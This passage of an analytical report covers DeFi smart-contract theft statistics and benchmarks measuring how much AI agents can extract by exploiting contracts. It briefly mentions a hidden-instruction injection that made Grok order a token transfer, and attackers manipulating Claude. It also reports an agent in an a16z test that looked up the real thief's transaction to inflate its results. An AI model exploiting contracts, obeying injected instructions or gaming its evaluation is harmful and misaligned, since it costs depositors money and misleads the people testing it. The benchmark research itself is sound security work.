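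The amount of new code is also a poor guide to the number of new flaws. Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link between how many lines an OpenBSD release added and how many flaws came with them. One release added about 420,000 lines and 14 flaws, several of them in new cryptographic components, while another added about 400,000 lines and no flaws reported by the end of the study. If DeFi is similar, a hundred copies of a simple token could add fewer flaws than one original lending protocol.

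However, a programmer who copies a lending protocol's code also copies its mistakes, and those mistakes stay in the copy when the original team fixes its own code. Hundred Finance and Sonne Finance were both lending protocols built on code from Compound. Hundred Finance lost about $7 million in April 2023, and Sonne Finance lost about $20 million in May 2024 through essentially the same weakness, which was public knowledge by then.

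Copying can also help defenders, because one discovery may protect many contracts. SC Media's *Suspected North Korean DeFi backdoor attack thwarted* describes an attacker who planted a backdoor in thousands of contracts whose developers had left the same setup step unfinished. The contracts held over $10 million in total. Once a researcher noticed, several teams worked for 36 hours and got most of the money out. The attacker had apparently been waiting for months, perhaps for a larger target.

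Upgrades bring new flaws into protocols that people already trust. When a team replaces the logic behind a front contract, the protocol keeps its address, depositors and reputation, but its years without a theft are not evidence that the new code is safe. In August 2022, the bridge Nomad lost about $190 million because a routine upgrade had made it accept withdrawal messages that nobody had proved genuine.

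Connecting protocols can create a flaw without anyone changing existing code. For example, the savings pool from the first section might start lending against a token and take the token's price from a small exchange. Each contract would pass an audit of its own code, because the pool correctly lends up to 80% of the price it receives and the exchange correctly reports its latest trades. But someone who can push up the price on the exchange for a few minutes can borrow more than the token is worth and never repay. With 1,000 protocols there are 499,500 possible pairs, and adding one more creates another 1,000. Most pairs never interact, but new connections can keep creating such flaws, so repeatedly searching old code will not exhaust the supply.

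### Old contracts

If better search is exposing a backlog of hidden flaws, those flaws should show up first in contracts that nobody has looked at for years. Some of these contracts are unverified, meaning the developers never published the source code. Anyone can still download the compiled code from the ledger and use software to turn it back into roughly readable code. This used to be slow work for a specialist, but AI models are good at it.

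Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in June 2026 that thieves had taken $36.7 million through unverified contracts in six months. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports thefts from five protocols, while MetaTrader's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* refers to four contracts. Many bug bounty programs exclude unverified code, as MetaTrader notes, so white hats have little reason to read it, while thieves have more. Chainalysis cites AI as a reason to expect more of these thefts, but a patient person with the right software could have carried out any of them.

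The sum is small beside the more than $1 billion in thefts that Chainalysis counted over the same six months. One case, Truebit's loss of $26.2 million on January 8, 2026, makes up 71% of the smaller sum. The loss came through a contract from 2021. When the contract calculated the price of a very large purchase of Truebit's token, it produced a number too big for the space reserved for it. The number wrapped around, like a car's odometer passing 999,999, so the contract charged almost nothing.

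Truebit's flaw looks like part of a finite backlog. Since version 0.8, released in December 2020, Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has by default halted calculations that overflow, but Truebit's developers used an older version. New contracts rarely contain this mistake, so few replace the old ones that thieves empty or white hats rescue. Truebit's contract had held millions of dollars for nearly five years before the theft, which suggests that nobody capable of finding the flaw had examined the code.

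Aztec Connect is a less clear case. It was a rollup, a system that processes transactions in bundles and records the results on Ethereum, and its developers had retired it with money still inside. According to Chaliasos, thieves stole from it twice within a few days in June 2026, taking about $2.2 million each time. The first theft exploited a flaw in the contract that settled the bundles. The second exploited a missing check in the cryptographic circuit behind the emergency exit, which was meant to let users withdraw without the operator's help.

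Attackers exploited two different flaws in Aztec Connect within a few days, which suggests that flaws were not scarce. News of the first theft probably led others to search the code, and at least one of them found another way in. But nobody had much reason to deposit new money in a retired system, so each theft left less to steal, and old contracts like this can be emptied long before all their bugs are found.

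If a contract cannot be repaired, defenders can only persuade depositors to leave or take the money out themselves before a thief does. If this lowers *d* from 1.5 to 0.1 while *a* stays at 0.5, thieves get five sixths of the exploitable value instead of a quarter. If attackers searched faster, they would mostly steal the same money sooner, because defenders would have saved little of it anyway.

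How long thieves can keep robbing old contracts depends on how much exploitable money those contracts hold and how quickly newly abandoned protocols replace what is stolen. A handful of thefts in six months, with one making up most of the total, is too little data to estimate either. The age of the robbed contracts would be a better indicator. If thieves are working through a backlog, they should increasingly rob contracts from a few early years, and their takings should fall as those contracts empty. If newly abandoned protocols keep renewing the supply, thieves should start to rob contracts from 2024 and 2025 as the developers move on and leave money behind.

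## Have losses from contract bugs fallen?

Annual losses from DeFi thefts fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2024. Losses from contract bugs have not fallen since then, and the number of exploits rose in each of the first three quarters of 2026. People who follow the data closely still disagree about whether DeFi is getting safer, largely because they look at different figures.

### The fall after 2022

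In 2020 and 2021, deposits in DeFi and thefts from it grew together. Chainalysis estimates that thieves took $2.5 billion in 2021, $3.1 billion in 2022 and $1.1 billion in 2023 (Dolor, 2024, *Total Value of Crypto Stolen From DeFi Platforms in 2023 Plummets*). In 2023 the number of thefts fell by only 17% and the median amount stolen by 7%, but the average must have fallen by more than half. Most of the improvement therefore came because there were fewer very large thefts.

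Contract flaws also accounted for a smaller share of losses from the largest hacks. In OCCRP's *Funds Stolen from 2023 Crypto Thefts Down More Than 50% from 2022*, Mar Gimenez-Aguilar of the security company Halborn compared the 50 largest hacks of 2023 with those of earlier years and found that this share had dropped from 47% to 18%. Gimenez-Aguilar attributed the drop mainly to better security.

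But thieves had much less to steal. By 2023, the total value locked in DeFi was far below its 2021 peak, with a low of under $40 billion, according to MEXC. Losses of $1.1 billion were nearly 3% of that low, so the 2023 figures alone are weak evidence that money in DeFi had become safer.

CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading* puts losses at $534 million in 2024, down from a peak of $2.62 billion in 2022. Attacks on bridges had become less common, as had flash-loan attacks, in which a thief borrows and repays a huge sum within a single transaction. Meanwhile, The Defiant's *DPRK Hackers Avoid DeFi Lending Even as On-Chain Laundering Scales* reports that deposits, measured as total value locked (TVL), recovered from about $50 billion in 2024 to nearly $175 billion in October 2025.

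Chainalysis's December 2025 report, translated in PANews' *North Korean hackers have a "fat year"* (2026), found that TVL and losses rose together in 2020 and 2021 and fell together in 2022 and 2023, but that in 2024 and 2025 TVL recovered while losses stayed low. Losses would have more than tripled if thieves had kept taking the same share of deposits. Chainalysis suggested that protocols had become better protected, and cited the lending protocol Venus, which stopped a $13 million theft in September 2025.

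Another explanation Chainalysis offered is that thieves had moved on to personal wallets and centralized exchanges. In that case, much of the exploitable value could have remained in DeFi, which would be a natural target for an AI agent that is good at reading code and bad at deceiving people. Deposits may also have flowed mainly into a few large, well-tested protocols, which would lower the loss rate without making any contract safer.

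Losses from contract bugs were already rising. The *2025 Yearly Security Report* from Hacken, a company that audits contracts, attributes $512 million of 2025's losses to such bugs, and its percentages imply about $308 million for 2024. Losses grew by two thirds in a year, although deposits probably grew faster.

### More thefts in 2026

The tracing company TRM Labs counted 207 hacks across the whole cryptocurrency industry in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Losses fell over the same period from $2.3 billion to $972 million, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. But the Bybit theft accounted for about $1.5 billion of the earlier total, and without it losses would have risen by about a fifth. The median hack in the first half of 2026 took $219,000, while the mean was $4.7 million because Drift and Kelp DAO together lost $577 million.

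PeckShield's monthly hack counts, which Chaliasos cited up to August, kept rising through the autumn. PeckShield recorded about 26 major hacks in December 2025, according to PANews' *PeckShield* (2026). Coin Insider's *Crypto Hack Losses Fall 95.9% to $268.8 Million in November* gives 56 for October 2026 and 64 for November. These counts cover far more than DeFi. Half of November's losses came from an attack on the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The attackers moved money out of the bank's own account and may then have converted it into cryptocurrency.

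CertiK (2026) found no overall jump, counting 344 incidents in the first half of 2026 and 345 a year earlier. But phishing cases, in which a thief tricks someone into handing over money or access, fell from 132 to 63, while all other incidents rose 32%, from 213 to 281. That rise is still much smaller than the one TRM Labs found.

The first half of 2025 may also have been unusually quiet. Unlock Blockchain reports that the security company SlowMist counted 410 incidents in 2024 and only 200 in 2025, so a comparison with 2025 probably exaggerates the trend. A quiet 2025 can't explain the whole trend, though, because TRM Labs had never before recorded so many hacks in a six-month period.

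### Code exploits on their own

Contract bugs account for a small share of these totals by value, so losses from stolen keys can easily obscure their trend. Hacken's quarterly reports make it possible to track contract bugs separately. The last column below excludes each quarter's largest theft.

| 2026 | Code exploits | Losses | Largest theft | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 28 | $86.2 million | Truebit, $26.4 million | $2.2 million |
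| April to June | 44 | $87.7 million | Rhea Finance, $18.4 million | $1.6 million |
| July to September | 71 | $228 million | Tectonic, $120 million | $1.5 million |

The first two rows come from Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* and *Q2 2026 Security and Compliance Report*, and the third-quarter totals come from iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses*. Code exploits made up about 11% of the $764 million in losses that Hacken counted in the second quarter.

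Hacken's published sums imply that it classed the theft from Tectonic, a lending protocol, as a contract exploit, in which case Tectonic would account for more than half of the third-quarter contract losses. Hacken attributed $906 million to suppliers, development tools and security fixes not installed in time, and $228 million to smart contracts, leaving about $46 million for everything else. The quarter's four largest thefts hit the exchange Bitget ($387 million), the Bitcoin-based Liquid Network ($320 million), Tectonic ($120 million) and users of Coldcard, a device that stores keys ($115 million). Together they exceed $906 million, so at least one must fall outside that category. The $46 million remainder is too small for any of them, and the contract category has room only for Tectonic or Coldcard, not both. Tectonic belongs there because it is a lending protocol, while Coldcard is a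 hardware device.

The $228 million includes the Tectonic theft, although the thief kept little of that haul because the operators of Tectonic's blockchain reversed most of the transactions. Thieves took $108 million in the other 70 exploits, 80% more than the $60 million taken in the first quarter from contracts other than Truebit's.

The 2025 baseline of $512 million is also ambiguous, because Hacken's yearly report uses it both for losses from contract bugs and for all DeFi losses, including some from stolen developer keys. It probably refers to contract bugs, since Hacken's later quarterly figures put DeFi losses in 2025 at $647 million. The early 2026 figures have a smaller inconsistency. Hacken names Resolv Labs among the audited projects that lost money to contract exploits, but elsewhere lists its $25 million loss as a stolen key. The amounts in Hacken's breakdown by type of flaw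 are too small to include a second contract loss that large, so the $86.2 million total appears to exclude it.

After those checks, average losses from contract bugs were similar in both years, at $128 million a quarter in 2025 and $134 million a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. Two thefts made up most of the 2025 total: the exchange Cetus lost $223 million in May, and Balancer lost $128 million in November. Excluding those two and Tectonic's loss in 2026, losses rose from about $13 million a month in 2025 to $31 million a month in 2026.

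Most other companies report similar losses for the first half of 2026 but different numbers of thefts. Hacken counted 72 code exploits and $173.9 million in losses, while CertiK counted 204 and $151.6 million, so most of CertiK's additional cases must be small. TRM Labs counted 125, and its percentages imply losses of at most about $209 million. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* is the outlier, with 94 incidents and $713 million in losses. If Beosin classed the Kelp DAO theft as a contract flaw, that would explain about half of the difference between its loss figure and Hacken's.

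Hacken's category is also narrower than the range of flaws a code-reading agent might find. Liquid lost its money because a software flaw let someone create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them. An error dating from 2021 made Coldcard's secret keys easier to reconstruct. Counting both as code flaws would nearly triple the third-quarter total, from $228 million to $663 million. A forecaster interested in AI agents may well want to include them, even though neither was a smart contract bug.

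### Fewer deposits to steal

The dollar totals for 2026 also hide a large fall in deposits. TVL dropped from about $115 billion in January to $70 billion in June. Assuming that it fell steadily, the first two quarters compare as follows:

| Code exploits in Hacken's data | January to March | April to June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 28 | 44 | up 57% |
| Total losses | $86.2 million | $87.7 million | up 2% |
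| Average loss | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | down 35% |
| Yearly losses as a share of TVL | 0.33% | 0.43% | up 30% |

Someone could use this table to argue that DeFi became safer, more dangerous or neither, depending on the measure. Losses as a share of TVL are most useful to a depositor, because they approximate the chance of losing a given dollar. Total losses are more useful for forecasting how much money thieves can make. The number of exploits better indicates how many attackers are active, or how productive they are.

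Losses from contract bugs in 2025 were between 0.3% and 0.4% of TVL, depending on whether TVL is taken as October's $175 billion or December's $119 billion. The rate stayed at that level in the first half of 2026. If TVL remained near $70 billion over the summer, the annualized rate for the third quarter was about 1.3%, or 0.6% excluding Tectonic. The improvement that Chainalysis saw in 2025 therefore lasted at least through the first half of 2026, but it was probably fading by September.

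These rates are rough, because published figures for TVL vary widely. A theft can also raise the loss rate both by adding to losses and by frightening depositors into withdrawing, which lowers TVL. After one of the April thefts, investors withdrew about $9 billion in two days from a lending protocol that the thieves had used to launder the proceeds, according to Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink*. The rates are also averages across protocols with very different risks. If most exploits hit small protocols, as Chaliasos argues, depositors in those protocols face a much higher loss rate than depositors in Aave.

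Optimists often cite the median loss. In July 2026, Haseeb Qureshi of the investment company Dragonfly called fears of a "hackpocalypse" a false alarm. According to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), he argued that thieves were taking fewer dollars a month than before, even with April included, and that the median hack was getting smaller.

If AI made small targets worth attacking, we would expect the median loss to fall even if no protocol became safer. Suppose thieves steal $1 million from each of ten protocols one year. The next year they do the same again, and also take $100,000 from each of fifteen smaller protocols. The median loss falls from $1 million to $100,000, although total losses rise from $10 million to $11.5 million.

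Medians from different companies are not comparable, because each company decides how small a theft it will record. For the first half of 2026, CertiK's median was $139,000 and TRM Labs' was $219,000. Both are far below CryptoSlate's median of $1.5 million for 2025, but much of that apparent fall could come from differences in which cases each company included.

### How much can yearly totals show?

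Qureshi's point about dollars per month held until October. Frances reports in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* that thefts of all kinds had reached $2.24 billion by the end of September, compared with $2.48 billion a year earlier. On October 29, thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, raising the 2026 total to more than three times that of 2025. The Binance theft was unrelated to the number of bugs in DeFi contracts.

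Totals are unstable because thefts vary so much in size. In 2025 the three largest accounted for 69% of all losses, and the largest was more than 1,000 times the median, according to PANews. Code exploits vary less, but a single one can still reverse the trend. Hacken reports that losses from contract bugs fell by 67% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from $263.1 million to $87.7 million. The Cetus exploit accounts for $223 million of the earlier figure, and without it losses more than doubled, from about $40 million to $87.7 million.

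A rough calculation shows how little a single year can reveal. Cetus, Balancer and Tectonic were the only code exploits above $100 million in Hacken's data between January 2025 and September 2026, which is about 1.7 a year. If such thefts happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing exactly *k* of them in a given year is

*λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!*

If such thefts happen 1.7 times a year on average (*λ* = 1.7), 18% of years would have none and 24% would have three or more. The three thefts averaged $157 million each, so chance alone could easily change a year's losses by more than $400 million.

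If better security halved the rate, the chance of a year without a large code exploit would rise from 18% to 43%. Such a year would be just over twice as likely as if nothing had changed, so observing one should make someone only modestly more confident that security has improved. Several years of data would be more convincing, but the contracts, attackers and AI models would all have changed by then.

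Exploit counts depend much less on luck. If a normal quarter has 28 exploits, chance would usually move the count by five or six in either direction, and a rise to 71 is far outside that range. Part of the rise is probably due to companies getting better at noticing small thefts, but losses excluding the largest theft also rose, by 80%, over the same two quarters.

### Did AI cause the rise?

The timing of the rise in hacks is consistent with AI helping thieves. TRM Labs counted 84 hacks in the first three months of 2026, more than in the first six months of 2025, and coding agents were improving quickly during the rise. Anthropic's Mythos is an unlikely cause, since the rise began before Anthropic had given it to even a limited group of partners, and Bloomberg found no evidence that the thieves behind the April hacks had access to it. If AI was responsible, thieves were probably using publicly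 available models.

Nick Carlsen, who investigates North Korean thefts for TRM Labs, told Bloomberg that the Drift and Kelp DAO thieves very likely had help from AI, because the attacks were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. This is weak evidence that AI helps thieves find contract bugs. The Drift thieves spent months deceiving people, and the Kelp DAO thieves fed false information to a bridge, so AI may have helped them choose targets or plan without finding a flaw in a contract. The attacks may also have been more sophisticated because the thieves had improved without AI.

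More than half a dozen researchers told Bloomberg that they judge whether AI was involved in an attack by how sophisticated it was, which methods the thieves used and how hard the target would have been to find. They also treated the sudden increase in thefts as a sign of AI use, which is circular reasoning if the question is what caused the increase.

The age of the exploited contracts is better evidence. CertiK found that exploits of contracts more than a year old rose from 7 in October 2025 to 18 in May 2026. There were 73 in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate more than tripled. One would expect such a rise if AI had made it easy to read old code that people had never thought worth their time. Natalie Newson, an investigator at CertiK, interprets it that way, but told Cointelegraph that it is hard to prove that AI found any particular flaw.

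The security company Blockaid counted only about five exploits of legacy contracts in May and June combined, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. Most of the old contracts in CertiK's cases were probably still in use rather than abandoned, or the thefts were too small for Blockaid to record. Attackers can also copy a published exploit, which would produce a run of thefts from old contracts with or without AI.

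There are several other explanations besides cheaper search. In Cointelegraph's *Crypto Hackers Steal $168 Million from DeFi Protocols in Q1 2026*, Nick Percoco, the chief security officer of the exchange Kraken, ties hacks to market cycles and expects more of them when prices are rising and teams are launching new products. That fits 2021 well but the first half of 2026 poorly, since thefts multiplied while deposits fell by more than a third. TRM Labs points to the growing number of protocols and tokens. This explanation has more support, because 131 of the 204 code exploits CertiK recorded hit contracts less than a year old.

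AI could also have contributed by writing some of the bugs. Hacken thinks AI-generated code is probably already common in live protocols, but says nobody can measure how common because developers rarely record which lines a model wrote. In the supply model, AI-written bugs would raise *I*, whereas cheaper search raises *a*. The distinction matters for a forecast because checks before launch can lower *I* but don't protect contracts that already hold money.

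There is little direct proof that attackers have used AI to exploit contract code. Hacken found no code exploit in the second quarter that investigators had forensically tied to AI, and it called the supposed link between model releases and thefts speculation. An officer of the security company Cyvers also described the public forensic proof as limited. The clearest AI case in Hacken's report was an attack on an AI agent. In May, someone used a hidden instruction to get the agent Grok to order a transfer of about $174,000 in tokens, and then returned the tokens.

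The lack of proof that thieves are using AI is also only weak evidence that they aren't. A blockchain records an attacker's transactions, which look the same whether a person or a model found the flaw. AI companies can sometimes detect misuse of their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had manipulated Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. But a thief who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no record with an AI company, so even a large rise in AI-assisted exploits could produce very few confirmed cases.

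## What do AI agents extract in tests?

To measure how much an AI agent could steal, researchers copy a blockchain onto their own machine, let the agent rob a contract there and count the money. Anthropic published the best-known results of this kind in December 2025 and May 2026. In these tests, its agents took millions of dollars from contracts that people had already robbed, but only $3,694 from 2,849 contracts with no known flaws.

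### Robbing a copy of the past

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the test, SCONE-bench, in a research program run by Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. They started from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past exploits, and used three AI models to exclude thefts that involved stolen keys or deceived people. This left 405 contracts that lost money between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain or Base.

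For each contract, the software recreates the blockchain with the balances, prices and code of a chosen past moment. The agent gets the source code, data about the contract's holdings, programming tools and an hour to work, but isn't told what the flaw is. It also starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which would be worth billions of dollars on Ethereum. This matters less than it seems to, because a real thief can often borrow a very large sum through a flash loan.

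The agent succeeds if its program leaves it with at least 0.1 units more than it started with. The score is that gain in dollars, at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. The agent must use the simulated exchanges to sell what it steals, so the score reflects any fall in prices as it sells. The score does not subtract the cost of laundering, and nobody in the copy tries to stop the theft.

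Ten models, each given eight attempts per contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and extracted $550.1 million. Xiao and colleagues caution that this does not show whether the attacks would be profitable, because they chose contracts they knew were faulty. The models' training data could also have included accounts of the original thefts.

To check whether the models were relying on memory, the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Gizmodo reports that there were 34. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together succeeded in 19 of these cases, taking at most $4.6 million. Their success rate was 56%, compared with 51% on the full set, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the successes.

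Two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, supplied 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 brought in about $22,000 each. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from FPC, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also looked for other places with the same weakness. FPC accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million total for contracts robbed after June 1, 2025.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that AI agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits by themselves. That is true of the number of cases in their set, but the agents' $4.6 million is less than 1% of the $512 million that Hacken attributed to contract bugs that year. Either the largest thefts were not in the set or the agents could not reproduce them.

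They also compared the complexity of 48 contracts robbed in 2025 with the amounts stolen and found almost no correlation. The amounts depended instead on how much money each contract held. The zero-knowledge exploits of 2026 fit this well, since zkSecurity reports that the same mistake led to a $1.5 million rescue and a $10,000 theft. However, one of the 48 entries, a $104 million loss at Hegic Options, looks doubtful because Hacken's data for 2025 has no code exploit above $100 million except Cetus and Balancer. A false outlier of that size could hide a real correlation.

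### Scanning contracts that nobody was known to have robbed

An agent tested on past hacks never wastes time on a sound contract. To see what agents could earn without that advantage, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 over recently launched contracts on October 3, 2025, again on a private copy. They began with every contract launched on Binance Smart Chain over six months and narrowed the list in steps:

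| Condition | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Launched between April 1 and October 1, 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard format for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 in trading funds on decentralized exchanges | 2,849 |

About one contract in 3,300 passed every step. Each agent had one attempt per contract, and both found two zero-days worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a holder's rewards also changed balances. The other contract let outsiders claim fees that belonged to someone else.

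GPT-5, the cheaper of the two agents, cost $3,476 to run on all 2,849 contracts, or $1.22 per contract and $1,738 per flaw found. The average exploit brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109. That would not have covered an hour or two of a security researcher's time, let alone the cost of laundering the proceeds.

Other people found both flaws soon afterwards. Four days after the agents found the fee flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. The rewards flaw could have yielded about $2,500 at the time of the scan and nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers and were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group of security volunteers, when an anonymous white hat recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

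This competition matters because the scan barely broke even. If a rival had beaten GPT-5 to the money half the time, the expected revenue would have been $1,847, against the same $3,476 in costs.

Scanning is getting cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that over four generations of Claude, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about 70%. If the cost of the whole scan fell by as much, profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,330, though the total takings would still be $3,694. The saving might be smaller, because the 70% refers only to successful attempts, and almost all the money in a scan goes on contracts where the agent finds nothing. An attacker could reduce that spending by using simple signs, such as a contract's history, to skip unpromising contracts.

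### Why was the yield so low?

The average exploit in the live scan took about 1,400 times less than the average exploit of a past hack:

| Contracts | Exploits | Total taken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past hacks | 207 | $550.1 million | $2.66 million |
| Hacks after the models' training data ended | 19 | $4.6 million | $242,000 |
| The same, without the two largest | 17 | about $370,000 | about $22,000 |
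| Live contracts | 2 | $3,694 | $1,847 |

This supports the view that the theft record overstates what agents could take. A contract enters the record only if it had a flaw, held money and was robbed. Someone who picks contracts without knowing which ones meet these conditions will mostly search sound or nearly empty ones. The live scan brought in $1.30 per contract searched. Valuing each of the two flaws it found at the average past theft would have given an estimate of $5.3 million in total.

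But the comparison changes several things at once. The live scan covered newly launched tokens on one blockchain with at least $1,000 in trading funds. It excluded older contracts, and probably many bridges and lending pools, which hold much larger sums. Thieves took hundreds of millions of dollars through contract bugs in 2025, evidently from contracts outside the scan. Their takings did not collapse afterwards. Hacken's quarterly figures for January to September 2026 add up to 143 code exploits, with an average loss of $2.8 million.

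Two flaws are also far too few to estimate an average when most of the money comes from rare large thefts. A random sample of two of the 19 later hacks would miss both FPC and WebKeyDAO about 80% of the time. The estimated average would then be about $22,000, roughly a tenth of the true one.

The agents had one attempt at each live contract and eight at each past hack. Eight attempts at each live contract would presumably have found more flaws, but they would have cost about $27,800, so the agents would have had to extract 7.5 times as much to break even. Both agents ran on 2025 models, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

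The low yield therefore has at least two causes. The past cases were contracts that had been robbed, and they held more money than the contracts in the scan. The scan doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each. Only the first cause is a reason to discount the theft record, since an attacker who cares about money would choose richer targets than the scan did.

### When does a search pay?

About three months before the live scan, Gervais and Zhou worked out how much money a flawed contract must hold to make scanning worthwhile. Their system, A1, gives an AI model tools for reading a contract and its surroundings. The model writes an exploit, tests it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it based on what went wrong, up to five times.

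In one study, researchers ran six AI models twice on each of 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. The 432 runs cost $335 in total. At least one model succeeded on 26 contracts, and the best results for each contract added up to $9.33 million. One contract, Uranium, accounted for $8.59 million of that, or 92%. The other 25 averaged about $30,000.

An agent could exploit a flaw and still leave most of the money behind. The real attacker took $40.8 million from Uranium, nearly five times as much as the agent did. SafeMoon's attacker took $8.6 million, while the best agent took $10,339. Gervais and Zhou had designed A1 to prove that a flaw was exploitable, not to maximize the amount taken.

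They also checked whether the models had memorized old hacks. They deleted every function from eight of the contracts and asked the models to name the flaw, which should be impossible from what remained. They concluded that memorization was limited to a few well-known cases. Uranium seems to have been one of them, since three of the six models confidently named its flaw. The agents may therefore have memorized the flaw in the contract that accounts for nearly all of the $9.33 million.

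For the economics, Gervais and Zhou assumed that attackers and defenders have the same tool and that each side wins half the races to a flaw. Let *c* be the cost of a scan, *ρ* the share of contracts with a usable flaw, and *V* the money such a flaw exposes. The attacker's expected profit per scan is

*ρ × V / 2 − c*

A defender who finds the flaw first receives a bounty, which is a fraction *b* of the money, so the defender's expected profit is

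*ρ × b × V / 2 − c*

Setting *c* at $3, *ρ* at one in a thousand and *b* at 10% gives the break-even points from the first section, $6,000 for the attacker and $60,000 for the defender. The difference compounds as each side spends its proceeds on more scans. Finding a $100,000 flaw earns an attacker enough to pay for about 33,000 more scans, but a defender only enough for 3,300. Gervais and Zhou argue that restoring the balance would take bounties close to the full sum at risk, or defensive scans that cost a tenth as much.

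The formulas assume that a scan always finds a flaw if there is one, but the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in only 54% of its runs. Including that success rate would raise the attacker's break-even point to about $11,000.

The "defender" in this calculation is also an outsider who scans other people's contracts for bounties. A team that scans its own code before launch doesn't have to race anyone and protects the whole sum. By the same reasoning, if a thief would otherwise have found the flaw, the team's scan pays for itself once *V* exceeds *c/ρ*, or $3,000, which is half the attacker's break-even point. Attackers have the economic advantage only once the contract is live and the search is left to outsiders.

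The live scan fits these assumptions fairly well. The agents found flaws in 0.07% of contracts, close to the assumed 0.1%. The average flaw brought in much less than $6,000, and the scan broke even only because GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract instead of $3 and the calculation left out competition from rivals.

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how much starting late reduces an agent's chance of success. They could date the flaw precisely in about half of the cases, and in half of those it had been open to attack for more than 24 days. They report in their summary that success drops from 86–89% with immediate detection to 6–21% after a week's delay. This comparison exaggerates the effect because the higher figures count only whether the agent finishes in time, while the lower ones also count whether it finds an exploit at all. If both figures include both conditions, o3-pro's chance of success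 falls from 46.5% to 21%.

### Twelve out of twelve

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench of 12 contracts. Their exploits all came to light after January 1, 2026, later than any tested model's training data. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit Makina, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit.

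Cheng and colleagues plotted each model's total against its release date. The total doubled every 1.1 months up to Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months from Opus 4.5 onward.

One contract, Truebit, probably accounts for much of this. The real thief took about $26 million from it, which would be three quarters of the $35 million if Mythos Preview took as much. If one model can exploit ten contracts worth $4 million in total, and its successor can exploit the same ten plus Truebit, the total jumps from $4 million to $30 million. That one additional success adds almost three doublings, or two months of the trend.

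The earlier results show the same pattern over a longer period. According to Xiao and colleagues, the share of later hacks that agents could reproduce rose from 2% to 56% in a year (28-fold), while the amount they extracted rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million (920-fold). Agents became much better at exploiting contracts, but the dollar trend greatly exaggerates the improvement because it depends heavily on when agents became able to exploit the richest contracts.

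Huang and colleagues provide a useful check with a larger set. They tested agents on 200 past exploits and, unlike in SCONE-bench, told them which function was faulty and what kind of flaw it had. They scored each agent by the share of the real thief's profit it recovered, with a maximum of 100% per case:

| Model | Average share recovered | Total taken | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
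| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average share, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much money. GLM-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5.4 on most contracts and still took more in total. Huang and colleagues drew these cases from a collection of 541 thefts, in which the median profit was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest theft, at $513 million, made up nearly half the total. So even with 200 cases, a few lucky successes can change the ranking.

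The trend also can't continue for long. If the amount extracted kept doubling every 0.7 months from $35 million, it would pass $70 billion, the total deposited in DeFi in June 2026, in under eight months. The test's limit is much lower, because an agent can't take more than the tested contracts and the markets around them held. Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in the set, so until the testers add new ones, a better model could raise the total only by draining the same contracts more thoroughly.

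More importantly, a robbed contract stays in the test permanently, with all its money restored. Agents could therefore go from reproducing 2% of past thefts to reproducing all of them even while exploitable value in live contracts was shrinking. In the supply model, the trend is evidence that *a*, the speed at which attackers search, could rise, but it is not evidence about *S*, the amount of money still exposed.

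### Did the agents have help?

A smaller experiment by a16z crypto, a firm that invests in blockchain companies, shows how easily such a test can go wrong. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes how an agent built on GPT-5.4 tried to reproduce 20 past thefts from Ethereum protocols in which the attacker had manipulated a price. The agent reproduced ten, but the testers then discovered that it had been looking up the real thief's transaction, which was on the ledger shortly after the point at which they had copied it. Once they cut off access to later data, the agent reproduced two.

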